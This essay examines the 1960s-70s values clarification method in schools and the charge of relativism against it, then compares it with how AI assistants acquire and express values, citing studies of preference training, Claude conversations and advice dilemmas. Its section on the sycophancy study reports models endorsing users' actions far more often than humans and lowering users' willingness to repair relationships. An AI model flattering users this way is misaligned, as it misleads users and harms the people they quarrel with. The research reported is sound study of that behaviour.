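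Some of Smitch's other arguments are weaker. The handbook says there is no right way to use the exercises, and he took this to mean that nobody could use them badly, which its authors surely did not intend.

### Why respect did not seem imposed

Some teachers of the period thought that teaching even honesty and kindness would impose their values on children. Yet, as Dabdoub points out, people did not object in the same way to values clarification's emphasis on respect. The handbook told teachers to encourage "openness, honesty, acceptance and respect", and students could hardly take part in the lessons without showing these qualities to some degree.

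Perhaps respect seemed more like a rule of discussion than a moral position. A teacher who says "let her finish" is not taking sides on censorship or the draft. Respect was also popular, and Dabdoub concludes that even a divided society can agree on some values and teach them openly. That may be so, but respect is still a value even if nearly everyone shares it. A student who believes that a classmate's religious error endangers his soul may feel that correcting him is kind, but under the rule against condemning his views, she has to hold back during the lesson.

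Raths and his co-authors tried to reduce the demand by asking students to accept all people without approving of all values. This helps, since a student can still think her classmate is wrong, but the rule still isn't neutral between people who want to correct others and people who are happy to leave them alone.

### Obedience as a test case

Defenders of the method can reply that its values are conditions of any free inquiry. Students can't find out what they think if classmates mock them, if they lie about their reasons, or if they are allowed to consider only one answer. If this is right, a teacher who insists on these conditions is no more partisan than a referee who enforces the rules of football.

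The reply can be tested on a seventeen-year-old who believes that her parents and the elders of her congregation should decide whether she goes to university. She can listen politely and say honestly what she thinks without compromising that belief. Considering alternatives is harder, because even if she can describe life as a student in another city, treating it as a real option may seem disloyal to her. The teacher then asks whether her choice is really her own. Raths and his co-authors listed "cultural or religious dogma" and "rules and regulations" among the traditional approaches that cannot lead to values as they defined them, so her strongest conviction may not count as a value.

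She could choose to obey. A monk vows obedience after years as a novice, during which he was free to leave, so his obedience could easily pass the seven tests. This answer works for many religious people, who regard their faith as a commitment they have made. It works less well for a student who thinks her parents' authority binds her whether or not she accepts it. The teacher can count her obedience as a value only by describing it as her own decision, and the student may think this misses the whole point of obeying.

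There is good reason to ask her anyway, because willing obedience looks much like fear from the outside, and a teacher who never asks may be abandoning a student who badly wants to leave. Many people would accept this reason, but it is a moral argument for autonomy. Accepting it means taking a side, by judging that protecting the frightened student matters more than sparing the willing one an unwelcome question.

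Some educators have taken that side more bluntly. *Smashing Down "Old" Ways of Thinking* describes education professors who, in 2014, defined critical thinking in the words of the title. They explained that this meant using new ideas instead of knowledge or values "from a bygone era". The article criticizes this definition for disregarding learners who value old knowledge. Values clarification was more generous, because students could examine an inherited value and keep it. Even so, inherited values carried more of the burden of proof. Teachers asked students whether they had freely chosen their parents' religion, but the method gave teachers no particular reason to ask the same question about the value students placed on free choice.

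The reply therefore succeeds for part of the list. Almost any useful discussion, including one among the elders, requires some honesty and a fair hearing. But a teacher who ranks a person's own choice above inherited authority is no longer neutral in procedure, because discussion does not require that ranking in the same way.

### How a model acquires values that no prompt mentions

A language model also brings values to a conversation, but these come from its training. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, in which some ways of life appear more often, and more favourably, than others. They then train it on examples of good replies and on people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose a rater compares two answers to someone thinking of moving away from home, and one is better organized and also encourages independence. The rater picks it because it is easier to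 read, but the data contain only the choice. If well-organized answers often encourage independence, training will reward both qualities. The model will then already have this tendency when a designer writes "do not recommend anything" in its prompt.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label the values expressed in each reply in four public collections of such choices. They found over 66,000 pairs in which only one reply expressed empathy, and about 31,000 in which only one expressed honesty. They warn that developers who train on these collections may change a model's values without meaning to. Their counts, though, don't show a consistent push towards the familiar virtues. In the honesty pairs, raters had preferred the reply that didn't express honesty about 55 per cent of the time, presumably for other reasons. The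 labels are also rough, as people who checked a sample confirmed the label in 77 per cent of cases on average, but in only 38 per cent for empathy.

To find out what a consistent push would do, the researchers reversed the raters' choices where necessary, so that the reply expressing a given value always won. They did this for fifteen values, one at a time, with eight fairly small open models. They also tried simply instructing the models to express the value. Then they had each model write about political issues in response to 6,360 prompts, and counted how often the value appeared. The results for two versions of one model, averaged over the fifteen values, show how much depends on earlier training:

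| | Unchanged | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before chat training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral after chat training | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

Extra training by itself made little difference to the finished chat model, although an instruction changed it a great deal.

Encouraging one value also affected others. Models pushed towards creativity often expressed innovation too, and those pushed towards justice expressed fairness, as expected for words so close in meaning. But whichever value the researchers chose, the models on average also showed more empathy and gave users more validation. For Mistral, open-mindedness produced the most empathetic language of any value. A developer who trains an assistant to be open-minded so that it will be non-judgemental might therefore also make it more approving.

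Pushing the models towards particular values also changed how often they refused harmful requests. Models pushed towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before. Those pushed towards creativity refused less often, and complied even more readily than those pushed towards violence or deception.

Arora and colleagues measured these side effects in models that had received both the training and the instruction, so they can't tell how much came from training alone. They also treat the increase in validation as a sign of sycophancy, but a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still disagree with them. No users took part, so the researchers rely on other people's experiments for the claim that validation makes people overconfident or dependent.

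### The values Claude expressed in ordinary use

Small models writing about politics may have little in common with a commercial assistant giving advice. In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that appeared in real conversations with Claude. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended on more than facts. About nine-tenths of the original sample involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

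"Values in the Wild" counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to influence a reply. Suppose a user complains that their job doesn't match their role. If Claude suggests reshaping the role, it expresses "personal agency", and if it suggests using the situation to build new skills, it expresses "professional growth". Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the labelling, and found 3,307 different values. To protect users' privacy, it recorded only the values they had stated outright.

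The most common values were those of a conscientious employee. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Other values depended on the subject. When people asked for relationship advice, for example, Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Many counsellors would approve, but the idea of a healthy boundary includes a view of how much relatives may ask of one another. The daughter who wants to put her parents first might call the same boundary selfish. Claude also expressed "filial piety", but only rarely.

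The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the user's own values:

| Response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |

The remaining conversations had no clear value to respond to. When there was a clear value, Claude supported it about two-thirds of the time and resisted it about one time in twelve. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where people are most likely to be working out what matters to them.

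Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1 per cent of conversations where it supported the user's values and 15.3 per cent of those where it reframed them, but in only 1.2 per cent of those where it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is proper responsiveness or sycophancy.

Claude tended to state its values when it resisted or reframed the user's, and more often left them implicit in supportive conversations. Users therefore get the least warning of an assistant's values when it seems to agree with them, which is also when they are least likely to question those values. For example, an assistant asked for help hacking an account will bring up ethics, but if asked for advice about a demanding mother, it may suggest sensible ways to spend less time with her without mentioning the values behind that advice.

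The researchers recognize that having Claude label its own conversations could bias the results, since a model trained to be helpful may apply the label "helpfulness" too readily. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8 per cent of the time, but this check could miss values that both they and the model took for granted.

The study reveals even less about how Claude influenced users, because the researchers did not record who expressed a value first. If Claude introduced "authenticity" and the user adopted it two messages later, the result would look the same as if Claude had mirrored the user. The researchers also did not follow up with users to see whether they had set a boundary or still thought doing so was a good idea.

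### When growth competes with connection

Counting the values an assistant mentions doesn't show which it favours when two conflict. An assistant could mention family and career equally often and still favour career whenever someone had to choose. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested this with 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. More than half came from a forum for questions to women and nearly a third from one about careers. The rest came from a forum about friendship and one for questions to men.

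Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability. The researchers sorted the 2,288 resulting values into four groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. These groups correspond closely to Schwartz's. The researchers then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one option in each dilemma without giving reasons. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 per cent of the choices unchanged.

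For each group of values, they calculated a winning rate:

winning rate of growth = (share of wins against achievement + share against security + share against connection) / 3

For instance, if a model chose growth over achievement in 50 per cent of the dilemmas between them, over security in 60 per cent and over connection in 70 per cent, the winning rate for growth would be 60 per cent.

Benevolence and connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models, significantly below each of the other groups. Growth also beat security in all three, though it did not differ reliably from achievement. The preference for growth over connection appeared in every forum, including the one about friendship, and was statistically significant except in DeepSeek's choices in the men's forum. The models adapted somewhat to the subject. Security won more often, and growth less often, in the women's forum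 than in the careers forum.

Chen and colleagues treat a winning rate of 50 per cent as neutral, but it is hard to see why. People seldom ask strangers about a friendship that is going well. If many of the posts described friends who lied or exploited the writer, a sensible adviser would often recommend leaving, and connection would lose in those cases. The researchers did not compare the models with human advisers who had read the same posts, so the result does not show whether the models were biased.

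Assigning one value to each option also simplifies the dilemmas. Someone might stay in a small town for stability, but also because her brother lives there. Having to pick an option without explanation is also very different from being allowed only to ask questions. A model might favor growth in the first case and still ask about the brother first in the second.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study users. The models' preference for growth over connection resembles the shift towards personal focus that Rahman and colleagues measured in people who talked to chatbots. But Rahman and colleagues used different models, which could not recommend anything, and most of the shift they measured came from achievement and power, not growth. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to measure which options a single model prefers, count the considerations it raises in conversation,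 and see whether its users' priorities shift in the same direction.

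## Accepting any answer and the charge of relativism

A guide whose values have shaped the conversation can still let the other person decide. Raths and his co-authors wanted teachers to accept any value that a student had chosen freely, after thinking about the alternatives, and felt proud of. Critics concluded that values clarification was relativist, meaning that it treated no moral judgement as correct except relative to a person or group. According to Stewart, whom Taffee quotes, this was probably the most common criticism of the method.

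The critics made three different complaints. Some objected to what the method's creators had written, some to what a teacher would have to believe to accept every answer, and some to what students would pick up from the lessons.

| Charge | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The method asserts relativism | Its authors wrote that values are personal and have no right answers. To write this is to deny that a moral judgement can be correct for everyone. | The authors were relativists. |
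| The method presupposes relativism | Teachers accept every value a student reaches. Doing so makes sense only if no value is better than another. | The method depends on relativism, even if nobody says so. |
| The method teaches relativism in practice | Students learn from how teachers treat a question. Teachers treat moral questions like questions of taste. | Students come to believe that morality is a matter of taste. |

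Either of these charges can be true without the other, since a teacher with firm convictions might give students the impression that anything goes, and a convinced relativist might run a strict classroom.

### What the authors wrote

Critics easily found sentences that seemed to support the charge of relativism. Raths and his co-authors called values "personal things" and wrote that they could not be certain which values would suit any particular person, because life differs across times and places. Wagner (1981), in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism*, quotes the line "There really is no right answer" from the 1972 handbook's advice on discussing who is to blame in a difficult situation.

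Some of this is not relativism. A doctor who is unsure which of two drugs will suit a patient doesn't think they are equally good. Calling values personal may only mean that nobody can hold a value on someone else's behalf.

In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg separates the fact that people have different values from the claim that no value is justified for everyone. He thought people often slipped from the first to the second. He had asked a graduate student whether a man should steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. She said yes, because life was a universal human value if anything was. When Kohlberg then asked whether there were any universal human values, she said no, all values were relative to one's culture. She had confused what everyone values with what everyone ought to value. Kazepides charges values clarification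 with the same confusion.

The handbook's line about blame is harder to excuse. It was meant to stop discussions from becoming contests, but a teacher can do that without telling the class that nobody in the story did anything wrong.

The authors also made claims that no relativist could accept. In 1966 they wrote that a person who doesn't use the valuing process is likely to live a less rich life, a judgement they introduced with the words "more objectively". A 1975 position paper by Kirschenbaum and his colleagues said that teachers should not judge one student's response better than another's, but that "here all relativism stops", because the method has values of its own. Ryan reports that the second edition of *Values and Teaching* (1978) denies that every belief is as good as another. But it also rejects making any view universal.

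So the charge of relativism fits particular sentences better than it fits the authors. They seem to have had definite moral opinions and used relativist language whenever they wanted to reassure someone that they weren't preaching.

### Whether accepting every answer requires relativism

The argument that the method presupposes relativism is unsound, because people often have good reasons to withhold a judgement they are quite sure of. An election official counts votes for a party she considers disastrous. A teacher may think a student's view of divorce is wrong but not say so, because she thinks a state school has no business trying to settle the question, or that the student will stop listening if he is told he is wrong.

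According to Suttle (1982), in *Moral Education Versus Values Clarification*, Simon opposed moralizing because he believed it mostly affects what people say and has little influence on how they live. Simon also rejected the laissez-faire approach of leaving children to work everything out alone, because things usually don't turn out all right. This second objection implies a standard for how children's lives should turn out, which would be odd for a relativist.

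Suttle's own complaint is that the method's supporters were inconsistent, because they treated all values as relative except the ones their method depended on. They listed apathy, flightiness and overconforming as faults in anyone, and purposefulness as a merit. Suttle's readers may fairly ask why a teacher who can know that apathy is bad for every student can't know the same about cruelty.

A defender might answer that purposefulness, like good eyesight, is useful whatever a person wants, so recommending it takes no side. But this also makes it a weak moral aim. Kazepides points out that scoundrels and rogues can be purposeful and enthusiastic too, and that it would be better if they were not.

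Lockwood made a related argument in his 1975 article. Taffee quotes his definition of ethical relativism, the view that "one person's values are as good as another's" and that nobody can show one moral opinion to be better. Lockwood thought that a method built on this view would require teachers who encourage tolerance to also tolerate students who choose intolerance. He also thought it would offer no constructive way to settle conflicts between two people's values.

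The problem of tolerance is manageable, because a teacher can let a student hold an intolerant opinion and still stop him from tormenting a classmate. Conflicts between people are a more serious difficulty. Suppose one flatmate prizes playing the drums at midnight and the other prizes sleep. Both have considered the alternatives, are proud of their choice and act on it every night. Each now has a clear value, but this has not brought them any closer to agreement.

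The method does have students consider consequences, but Ryan asks for whom. A student deciding whether to spread a rumour could carefully weigh the effect on her own popularity, and think about the victim only if she already cared about him or somebody brought him up. Suttle observes that nothing in the method would have discouraged even Hitler, who could have been clear about what he wanted and how he felt. No classroom exercise would have stopped Hitler, but a teacher who thinks a student's considered value is monstrous needs to be able to do more than ask whether the student has thought about the alternatives.

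A teacher can therefore accept every answer without being a relativist. But values clarification gives the teacher no standard for objecting to an answer that a student has thought about and likes.

### Honesty on tests

*Values and Teaching* itself contains the passage that critics used most effectively, a class discussion about honesty on pages 114 and 115. Kazepides reprints the discussion at length.

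The teacher says that some students think it best to be honest on tests, some think dishonesty is all right and some aren't sure. He asks whether there are other choices. Sam suggests being honest some of the time. Tracy says it might depend on the situation, since she isn't always honest when a friend asks about an ugly dress. Sam objects that a person has to be all one way or all the other, but the teacher tells him to wait, because they are still collecting alternatives. The teacher lists four possibilities on the board. He asks the students to look for more, consider the consequences of each and see which they prefer. Later they will discuss this in small groups.

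A student called Ginger asks if students can decide for themselves whether to be honest on tests in this class. The teacher says no. They can decide on the value, and he personally values honesty, but he will insist on honest tests. They may have more freedom to be dishonest in other areas of life. Ginger and Sam protest that he is telling them what to value. "Not exactly", he replies. What they value is up to them, but he can't give tests without a rule of honesty, and students who choose dishonesty as a value "may not practice it here".

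The teacher in this exchange forbids cheating and threatens consequences for it, so the exchange doesn't prove that the method permitted cheating, as critics sometimes claim. He also gives one real reason for the rule, that tests don't work without it. Kazepides doesn't address this reason when he calls the teacher's authority unjustified.

But the teacher stops there. If honesty on tests matters because other people rely on the results, it matters for the same reason in other classrooms and in much of life outside school. A student who cheats also takes advantage of classmates who studied. The teacher mentions none of this, and what he does say suggests, as Ginger understood, that honesty is his own preference, which he happens to be able to enforce.

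Kazepides also thinks the teacher wasted Tracy's remark about the dress. Tracy had found a case in which honesty conflicts with kindness, and the class could have discussed when one should give way to the other. Instead, the teacher put her example on the board beside plain dishonesty, as another option somebody might prefer.

The authors' general rule about unacceptable values is no better. Kazepides quotes a later page where they write that, when a child chooses a value the majority finds unacceptable, teachers must "deny him the right to carry the value to action". This does show that accepting a child's value never meant allowing every action based on it. But majorities are sometimes wrong. In 1966, at a school where most people supported racial segregation, the rule would have required teachers to stop a white student from eating lunch with Black classmates. By letting the group's opinion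 decide what students may do, the authors had moved from relativism about individuals towards relativism about groups.

A separate story about cheating also recurs in the debate. An experienced junior high school teacher told Kohlberg that she often discussed cheating with her class and always lost, because students still argued that it was all right even if she raised it ten times a year. She felt that if students had the right to build an argument, she had to accept their conclusion. Kohlberg used her remark to show that teachers need a theory of moral development. William Kilpatrick, a defender of traditional character education, later quoted much the same words in the Catholic Education Resource Center's *How Not to Teach Morality* to criticize Kohlberg's own method, the discussion of moral dilemmas. Neither says that she was using values clarification.

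Kohlberg imagined the story continuing with a student who has learned that all values are relative, gets caught cheating, and explains that cheating was right in his own hierarchy of values. A consistent relativist would have to accept this. Kohlberg listed values clarification among the "cop-outs" educators use to avoid the problem of relativism, but he said he wasn't criticizing the approach itself, which he considered a valuable part of social studies. He objected to teachers treating it as a complete answer, and to lessons that taught relativism as a fact, which he saw as indoctrination.

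### Moral questions and matters of taste

The voting exercise in the handbook shows why critics thought students would learn relativism whatever their teachers believed. Kilpatrick describes a list of questions that starts with how many students like long walks, picnics and yogurt, and moves on to how many approve of premarital sex and how many would legalize abortion. Students answer all of them the same way, by raising their hands. Kazepides gives a similar list, in which capital punishment and the existence of God appear alongside toothpaste and mouthwash.

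Wagner explains what is wrong with this by applying the method to soft drinks. To help children find out which drink they like best, a teacher would let them try several, ask them to remember how each tasted and have them name a favourite. The teacher could also ask which drink they usually buy and whether they mean to keep buying it. Nothing more is needed, because no argument could show that a child who prefers orange to lemon is mistaken. The seven tests suit this task very well, but Wagner objects that they stay the same when the question is whether to hit a child as a punishment.

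People can ask for reasons for a moral view and judge whether they are good, but no one is expected to argue for preferring orange to lemon. Wagner illustrates this with the Marquis de Sade. Even he thought he had to argue, in his novel *Justine*, for the view that moral principles are products of the imagination.

A list that mixes trivial and serious questions isn't necessarily harmful by itself. Newspapers print football results opposite war reports, and readers still take the war seriously. The effect depends largely on what the teacher does after the vote. Asking what makes abortion different from yogurt could even start a good lesson. The teacher might use a test that Kazepides recommends and ask whether students could accept everyone acting on the principle behind their answer. Under the method's rules, though, the teacher was more likely to ask whether students were proud of their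 answers.

Kilpatrick retells a story from the educationist Thomas Lickona about a teacher who tried the exercise "Twenty Things You Love to Do" with a low-achieving eighth-grade class. The four most popular answers were sex, drugs, drinking and skipping school. The students defended their choices, saying for instance that everyone drinks, and Kilpatrick says the method gave the teacher no way to persuade them otherwise. That criticism is slightly unfair, since she could have asked about consequences or told them what she thought. It also isn't clear that the students had become relativists, since they were answering a question about what they loved doing.

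Kilpatrick, Wagner and Kazepides use the design of the exercises to infer what students learned, but they do not show that students learned relativism. Researchers could have tested the inference by asking students, before and after a term of lessons, whether slavery would be right in a society where everyone approved of it, and comparing their answers with those of a class without the lessons. The charge that the method teaches relativism is still the most plausible of the three, because a teacher who never distinguishes an opinion from a taste gives students little reason to do so.

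### Wagner's dilemma

Simon claimed to offer moral education without indoctrination. Wagner argued that this was impossible for him, whichever way one understood the method:

1. Either values clarification contains a moral doctrine or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, it can't teach students to tell justified moral claims from unjustified ones, so it isn't moral education.
3. If it does, it leads students to adopt the doctrine without being able to justify it, so it indoctrinates them.
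4. Therefore it is not moral education without indoctrination.

A supporter could accept the second step without giving up much. Kohlberg already regarded values clarification as one part of a larger curriculum, and a counsellor who uses it to help a client choose a career doesn't need to call it moral education. The second step was a bigger problem for Simon, because he had presented values clarification as an alternative to the ways adults had always passed on their morals.

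The third step depends on Wagner's definition of indoctrination as causing people to believe something they cannot justify. This definition is too broad. Under it, a parent who teaches a two-year-old not to bite would be indoctrinating her, as would a teacher whose pupils learn that the Earth goes round the Sun without being able to prove it. It makes more sense to reserve the word for teaching that bypasses learners' own judgement of the reasons, even once they are old enough to judge them.

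It is also unclear which doctrine the method contains. Wagner calls it ethical egoism, meaning the view that an action is right solely because the person doing it prefers it. Philosophers normally use "ethical egoism" for the view that people ought to pursue their own interests. If a woman prefers to give her savings to strangers, doing so is right under Wagner's definition but may be wrong under the usual one. Wagner's definition is closer to individual relativism, a view the method's developers did not hold consistently.

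A teacher can avoid the dilemma by openly arguing for a doctrine. She might tell the class that she wants them to consider everyone a decision affects, explain that other people's lives matter as much as theirs do, and invite them to tell her why she is wrong. This is moral education that doesn't bypass anybody's judgement, though it gives up neutrality of content. Wagner's argument therefore doesn't rule out moral education, but it damages a programme designed to teach morality while seeming to have no moral position to defend.

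### What the defenders' replies answer

Defenders most often replied that accepting a person is different from approving of a value. Ryan quotes the 1978 edition as accepting a person's "total being" but not necessarily approving of "whatever someone may say or do". Most people understand this distinction. A nurse can treat a drunk driver kindly without approving of drunk driving.

This is a good answer to the charge that the method presupposes relativism, because it explains how a teacher could think a value wrong and still accept the student who holds it. But it doesn't adequately address the charge about what students learn. The patient knows that the nurse disapproves of drunk driving because nearly everyone does. When a student says he intends to get revenge on a former friend and the teacher thanks him for sharing, he can't tell whether the teacher accepts his plan or only him.

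The defenders also pointed out that teachers could share their own views, as long as they didn't impose them. Students who hear a teacher disagree at least learn that acceptance isn't approval. But a teacher who says "I personally value honesty" makes honesty sound like a personal taste, like a taste in music. If the teacher says "Cheating is unfair to the people who studied" instead, students hear a reason they can dispute.

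According to Ryan, the educational philosopher James Brummer defended the method in 1984 by arguing that relativism had never been one of its principles. Brummer thought its authors sounded like relativists because they were so anxious to avoid moralizing. He argued that the valuing process depends on freedom, justice, equality and rationality, which he considered valid for everyone. But he admitted that the further a theory of values education moves from relativism, the more open it is to the charge of moralizing.

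Ryan objected that freedom and equality can conflict, and that without a theory of justice nobody can say which should give way. He is right that a list of four ideals won't settle many arguments. But he asks for more than teachers need, because people don't need a complete theory of justice to know that it is wrong to betray a friend.

### When a user's value is cruel or rests on a mistake

People who use an assistant to help them state their values will sometimes say things that a decent listener would challenge. A man might conclude that family means loyalty, and that his sister, who once testified against him in court, should not learn that their father is dying. Another user might decide that protecting her baby matters most to her, and so refuse the measles vaccine because she believes it causes autism.

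The mother's case is easier because almost everyone shares her value and her mistake is about medicine. An assistant can tell her, without questioning what she cares about, that large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism and that measles can kill babies. She can't act on her value successfully unless somebody corrects her. Correcting her is consistent with neutrality of content, which applies to values and not to facts.

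False beliefs can be harder to separate from values when they concern other people. A user might want nothing to do with his neighbours because he thinks "people like that" are criminals. Evidence could correct that belief, but he may hold it because he already dislikes them. Showing him accurate statistics may then change nothing, and the assistant would still have to deal with the dislike.

The brother's case may not involve any factual mistake. The assistant could accept his anger as understandable and note that he cares about loyalty. It could ask what his father would want and how his sister would feel if she found out after the funeral. It could say that keeping a dying parent from his daughter seems cruel to both of them. It could also refuse to help him write a message telling her that their father is well. Someone can listen sympathetically, disagree and decline to help in the same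 conversation.

The teacher in the 1966 exchange enforced a rule without properly explaining why it was right. An assistant makes the same mistake if it refuses to write the message and says only that it can't help with the request. The brother learns that a company has a policy, but nothing about his sister.

### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written

AI companies have had to decide in advance how their models should behave in such conversations. Anthropic published a long document in January 2026, which it calls a constitution, describing the character and conduct it wants from Claude. OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, which first appeared in 2024 and which the company revised several times in 2025. Neither company asks its model to accept every value a user might hold:

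| Situation | Anthropic's constitution (2026) | OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious wrongs | Claude should respect basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture and abuse | The model should say clearly that violations of basic human rights, such as slavery, are wrong |
| Contested moral and political questions | By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, and it may decline to give one when asked | The model should describe the significant views fairly and should not steer the user towards an agenda of its own |
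| Facts | Claude should state what the evidence clearly shows, even if this is unwelcome | The model should not change the facts to suit the user's opinion |
| The user's own life | Claude should respect decisions that are the user's to make, and lean towards autonomy when the risk is only to the user | The model should respect the user's autonomy while caring about their long-term interests |

On contested questions, both companies take a position like the one Kirschenbaum and his colleagues took in 1975, when they claimed neutrality only on controversial issues. The companies are more careful about the reason they give for neutrality. Anthropic leaves open whether there is a single true ethics that applies to everyone, and wants Claude to treat moral questions as ones people are still investigating. An assistant that follows this can decline to take sides on abortion because thoughtful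 people disagree about it, without claiming that there is no right answer.

The two texts differ more in approach than in the behavior they prescribe. Anthropic relies largely on Claude's judgement and compares Claude's reticence to that of a professional who keeps their opinions to themselves at work. OpenAI relies more on stated defaults and worked examples. OpenAI also warns its models against sycophancy, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid deliberately vague answers meant to placate people.

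Neither company gives very definite guidance on the brother and his dying father. The question is neither a public controversy that divides reasonable people nor a case as clear as slavery, and the decision affects more than the brother's own life. Most of the conflicts that people bring to an assistant are probably more like this one than like abortion or genocide. In such cases the model has to weigh honesty, respect for the user and concern for an absent person with little help from the rules.

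### What uncritical approval does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model gets that balance wrong in the user's favour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they first compared eleven AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than the humans did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still took the writer's side about half the time.

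The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read an AI reply that either told them they had acted well or did not. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

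| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | About 62% higher with sycophantic AI | About 25% higher with sycophantic AI |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | About 28% lower with sycophantic AI | About 10% lower with sycophantic AI |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, presumably because people knew more about it and already had an opinion. They are still troubling because a single conversation produced them. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

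Frantzi and her co-authors had found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion about feminism. The two results are compatible. Praise may do little to change someone's view of a political question, but a person who has quarrelled with a friend wants to know whether they behaved badly, and a flattering reply tells them they didn't.

However, the experiments don't justify condemning the values clarification teacher. Raths and his co-authors told teachers to avoid praise as well as criticism, whereas the sycophantic model told people they were right. The experiments also compared flattering replies with less flattering ones, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of being challenged. To measure the effect of acceptance alone, researchers would need a third group whose chatbot listened, asked questions and never hinted at who was to blame. And the participants reported what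 they intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

Even so, the results make it harder to treat approval as the safe choice. The friend on the other side of the quarrel isn't in the conversation, so the friend's point of view may well go unmentioned unless the assistant raises it.

### The case for restraint

An assistant that simply tells people when they are wrong can do more harm than a teacher who moralizes. The teacher reaches about thirty students, who will have other teachers next year. Those teachers disagree with one another, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A popular model advises millions of people, and its mistakes all push them in the same direction.

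Suppose a million people ask the same assistant whether to break off contact with a relative, and it says yes slightly too often. If this tips the decision for one person in a hundred, 10,000 people cut off a relative because of a bias that no single conversation would reveal. A thousand counsellors with different biases would also make many mistakes, but they would not push everyone in the same direction. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its constitution for wanting Claude to be wary of promoting its own views.

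Moral opinions that seem obvious can also turn out to be wrong. An assistant trained on American writing from 1955 would have told gay users, kindly and confidently, that they were ill. Its makers would probably have considered this a fact that no reasonable person disputed. Today's models presumably have blind spots too, and a society is more likely to notice them if people work out their moral views separately.

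These are good reasons for an assistant to be slow to give verdicts, particularly when it has heard only one side of the story, but weaker reasons for it to keep quiet about facts or about people the user has left out. If the assistant asks the brother what his sister would say, he still makes the decision, but with more information. The argument from numbers also counts against flattery. An assistant that tells a million people they were right to be angry is promoting a moral view on a large scale, even though each of them takes it to be their own view.

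## What classroom trials found and why schools dropped the method

Critics predicted that the exercises would turn students into relativists, while supporters expected the exercises to help students find a sense of purpose. By the mid-1970s, researchers had begun to test how the lessons affected students.

Supporters of values clarification had promised many benefits. Dabdoub quotes Gordillo's summary of its aims, in which students become "self-confident, responsible, optimistic" and able to get on with society. Researchers therefore measured a wide range of outcomes. In a 1993 article for ASCD, the educationist James Leming lists self-concept, dogmatism, students' thinking about values, attitudes to school and its subjects, and behaviour related to their values. One doctoral student also measured reading achievement.

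### What the reviewers concluded

In 1978, Alan Lockwood, who had criticized the method on philosophical grounds three years earlier, reviewed more than ten studies of its effects. According to Dabdoub, he concluded that nobody had shown an effect on students' self-esteem, self-concept or personal adjustment. He also found no evidence that the lessons affected which values students developed.

Leming reviewed the research on values clarification in 1981, 1985 and 1987. In the ASCD article, he reports that results varied with the outcome studied, but that the predicted change seldom appeared in more than 20 per cent of studies.

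Kirschenbaum had published a more favourable review in 1976. He had co-written the best-selling handbook and was not a neutral judge, but a sympathetic reading of the early studies could be defended. If the lessons raised students' self-confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a short course, a trial comparing two classes of thirty would detect it only about one time in five. A 20 per cent success rate in trials could therefore come from a method that usually helped a little.

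By chance alone, about one test in forty should show a significant change in the predicted direction, so a true rate of 20 per cent would be hard to explain by luck. But Leming gave 20 per cent as a figure that studies seldom exceeded, and researchers are more likely to write up a success than a failure. The most Kirschenbaum's side could reasonably claim was that the method might have small, as yet undemonstrated benefits.

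Kohlberg's rival approach, in which students argue about moral dilemmas, did much better in trials. Leming reports that in about 80 per cent of the studies lasting a semester, students advanced by a quarter to a half of a stage on Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. These researchers had an easier task, because they measured one outcome and the lessons gave students direct practice in it. None of the studies Leming reviewed measured whether students behaved better.

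### Problems with the trials

Some of the trials could not have settled whether the method worked, even with better results. In *An Investigation into the Use of Raths' Values Clarification Strategies*, Dixon (1978) used a quasi-experimental design with eighth-grade pupils, meaning she did not assign them to the lessons at random. Their regular teachers administered questionnaires and rating forms that Raths himself had designed to measure "valuing and nonvaluing behavior".

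This is a natural way to do research in a school, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If one class becomes more purposeful than another, the cause may be its teacher, or the classes may have differed from the start. A teacher who has spent a term on the lessons may also notice signs of purpose that a stranger would miss or not count. And Raths's forms measured the traits he admired in students, so a quiet pupil who had thought hard about her values could still score badly.

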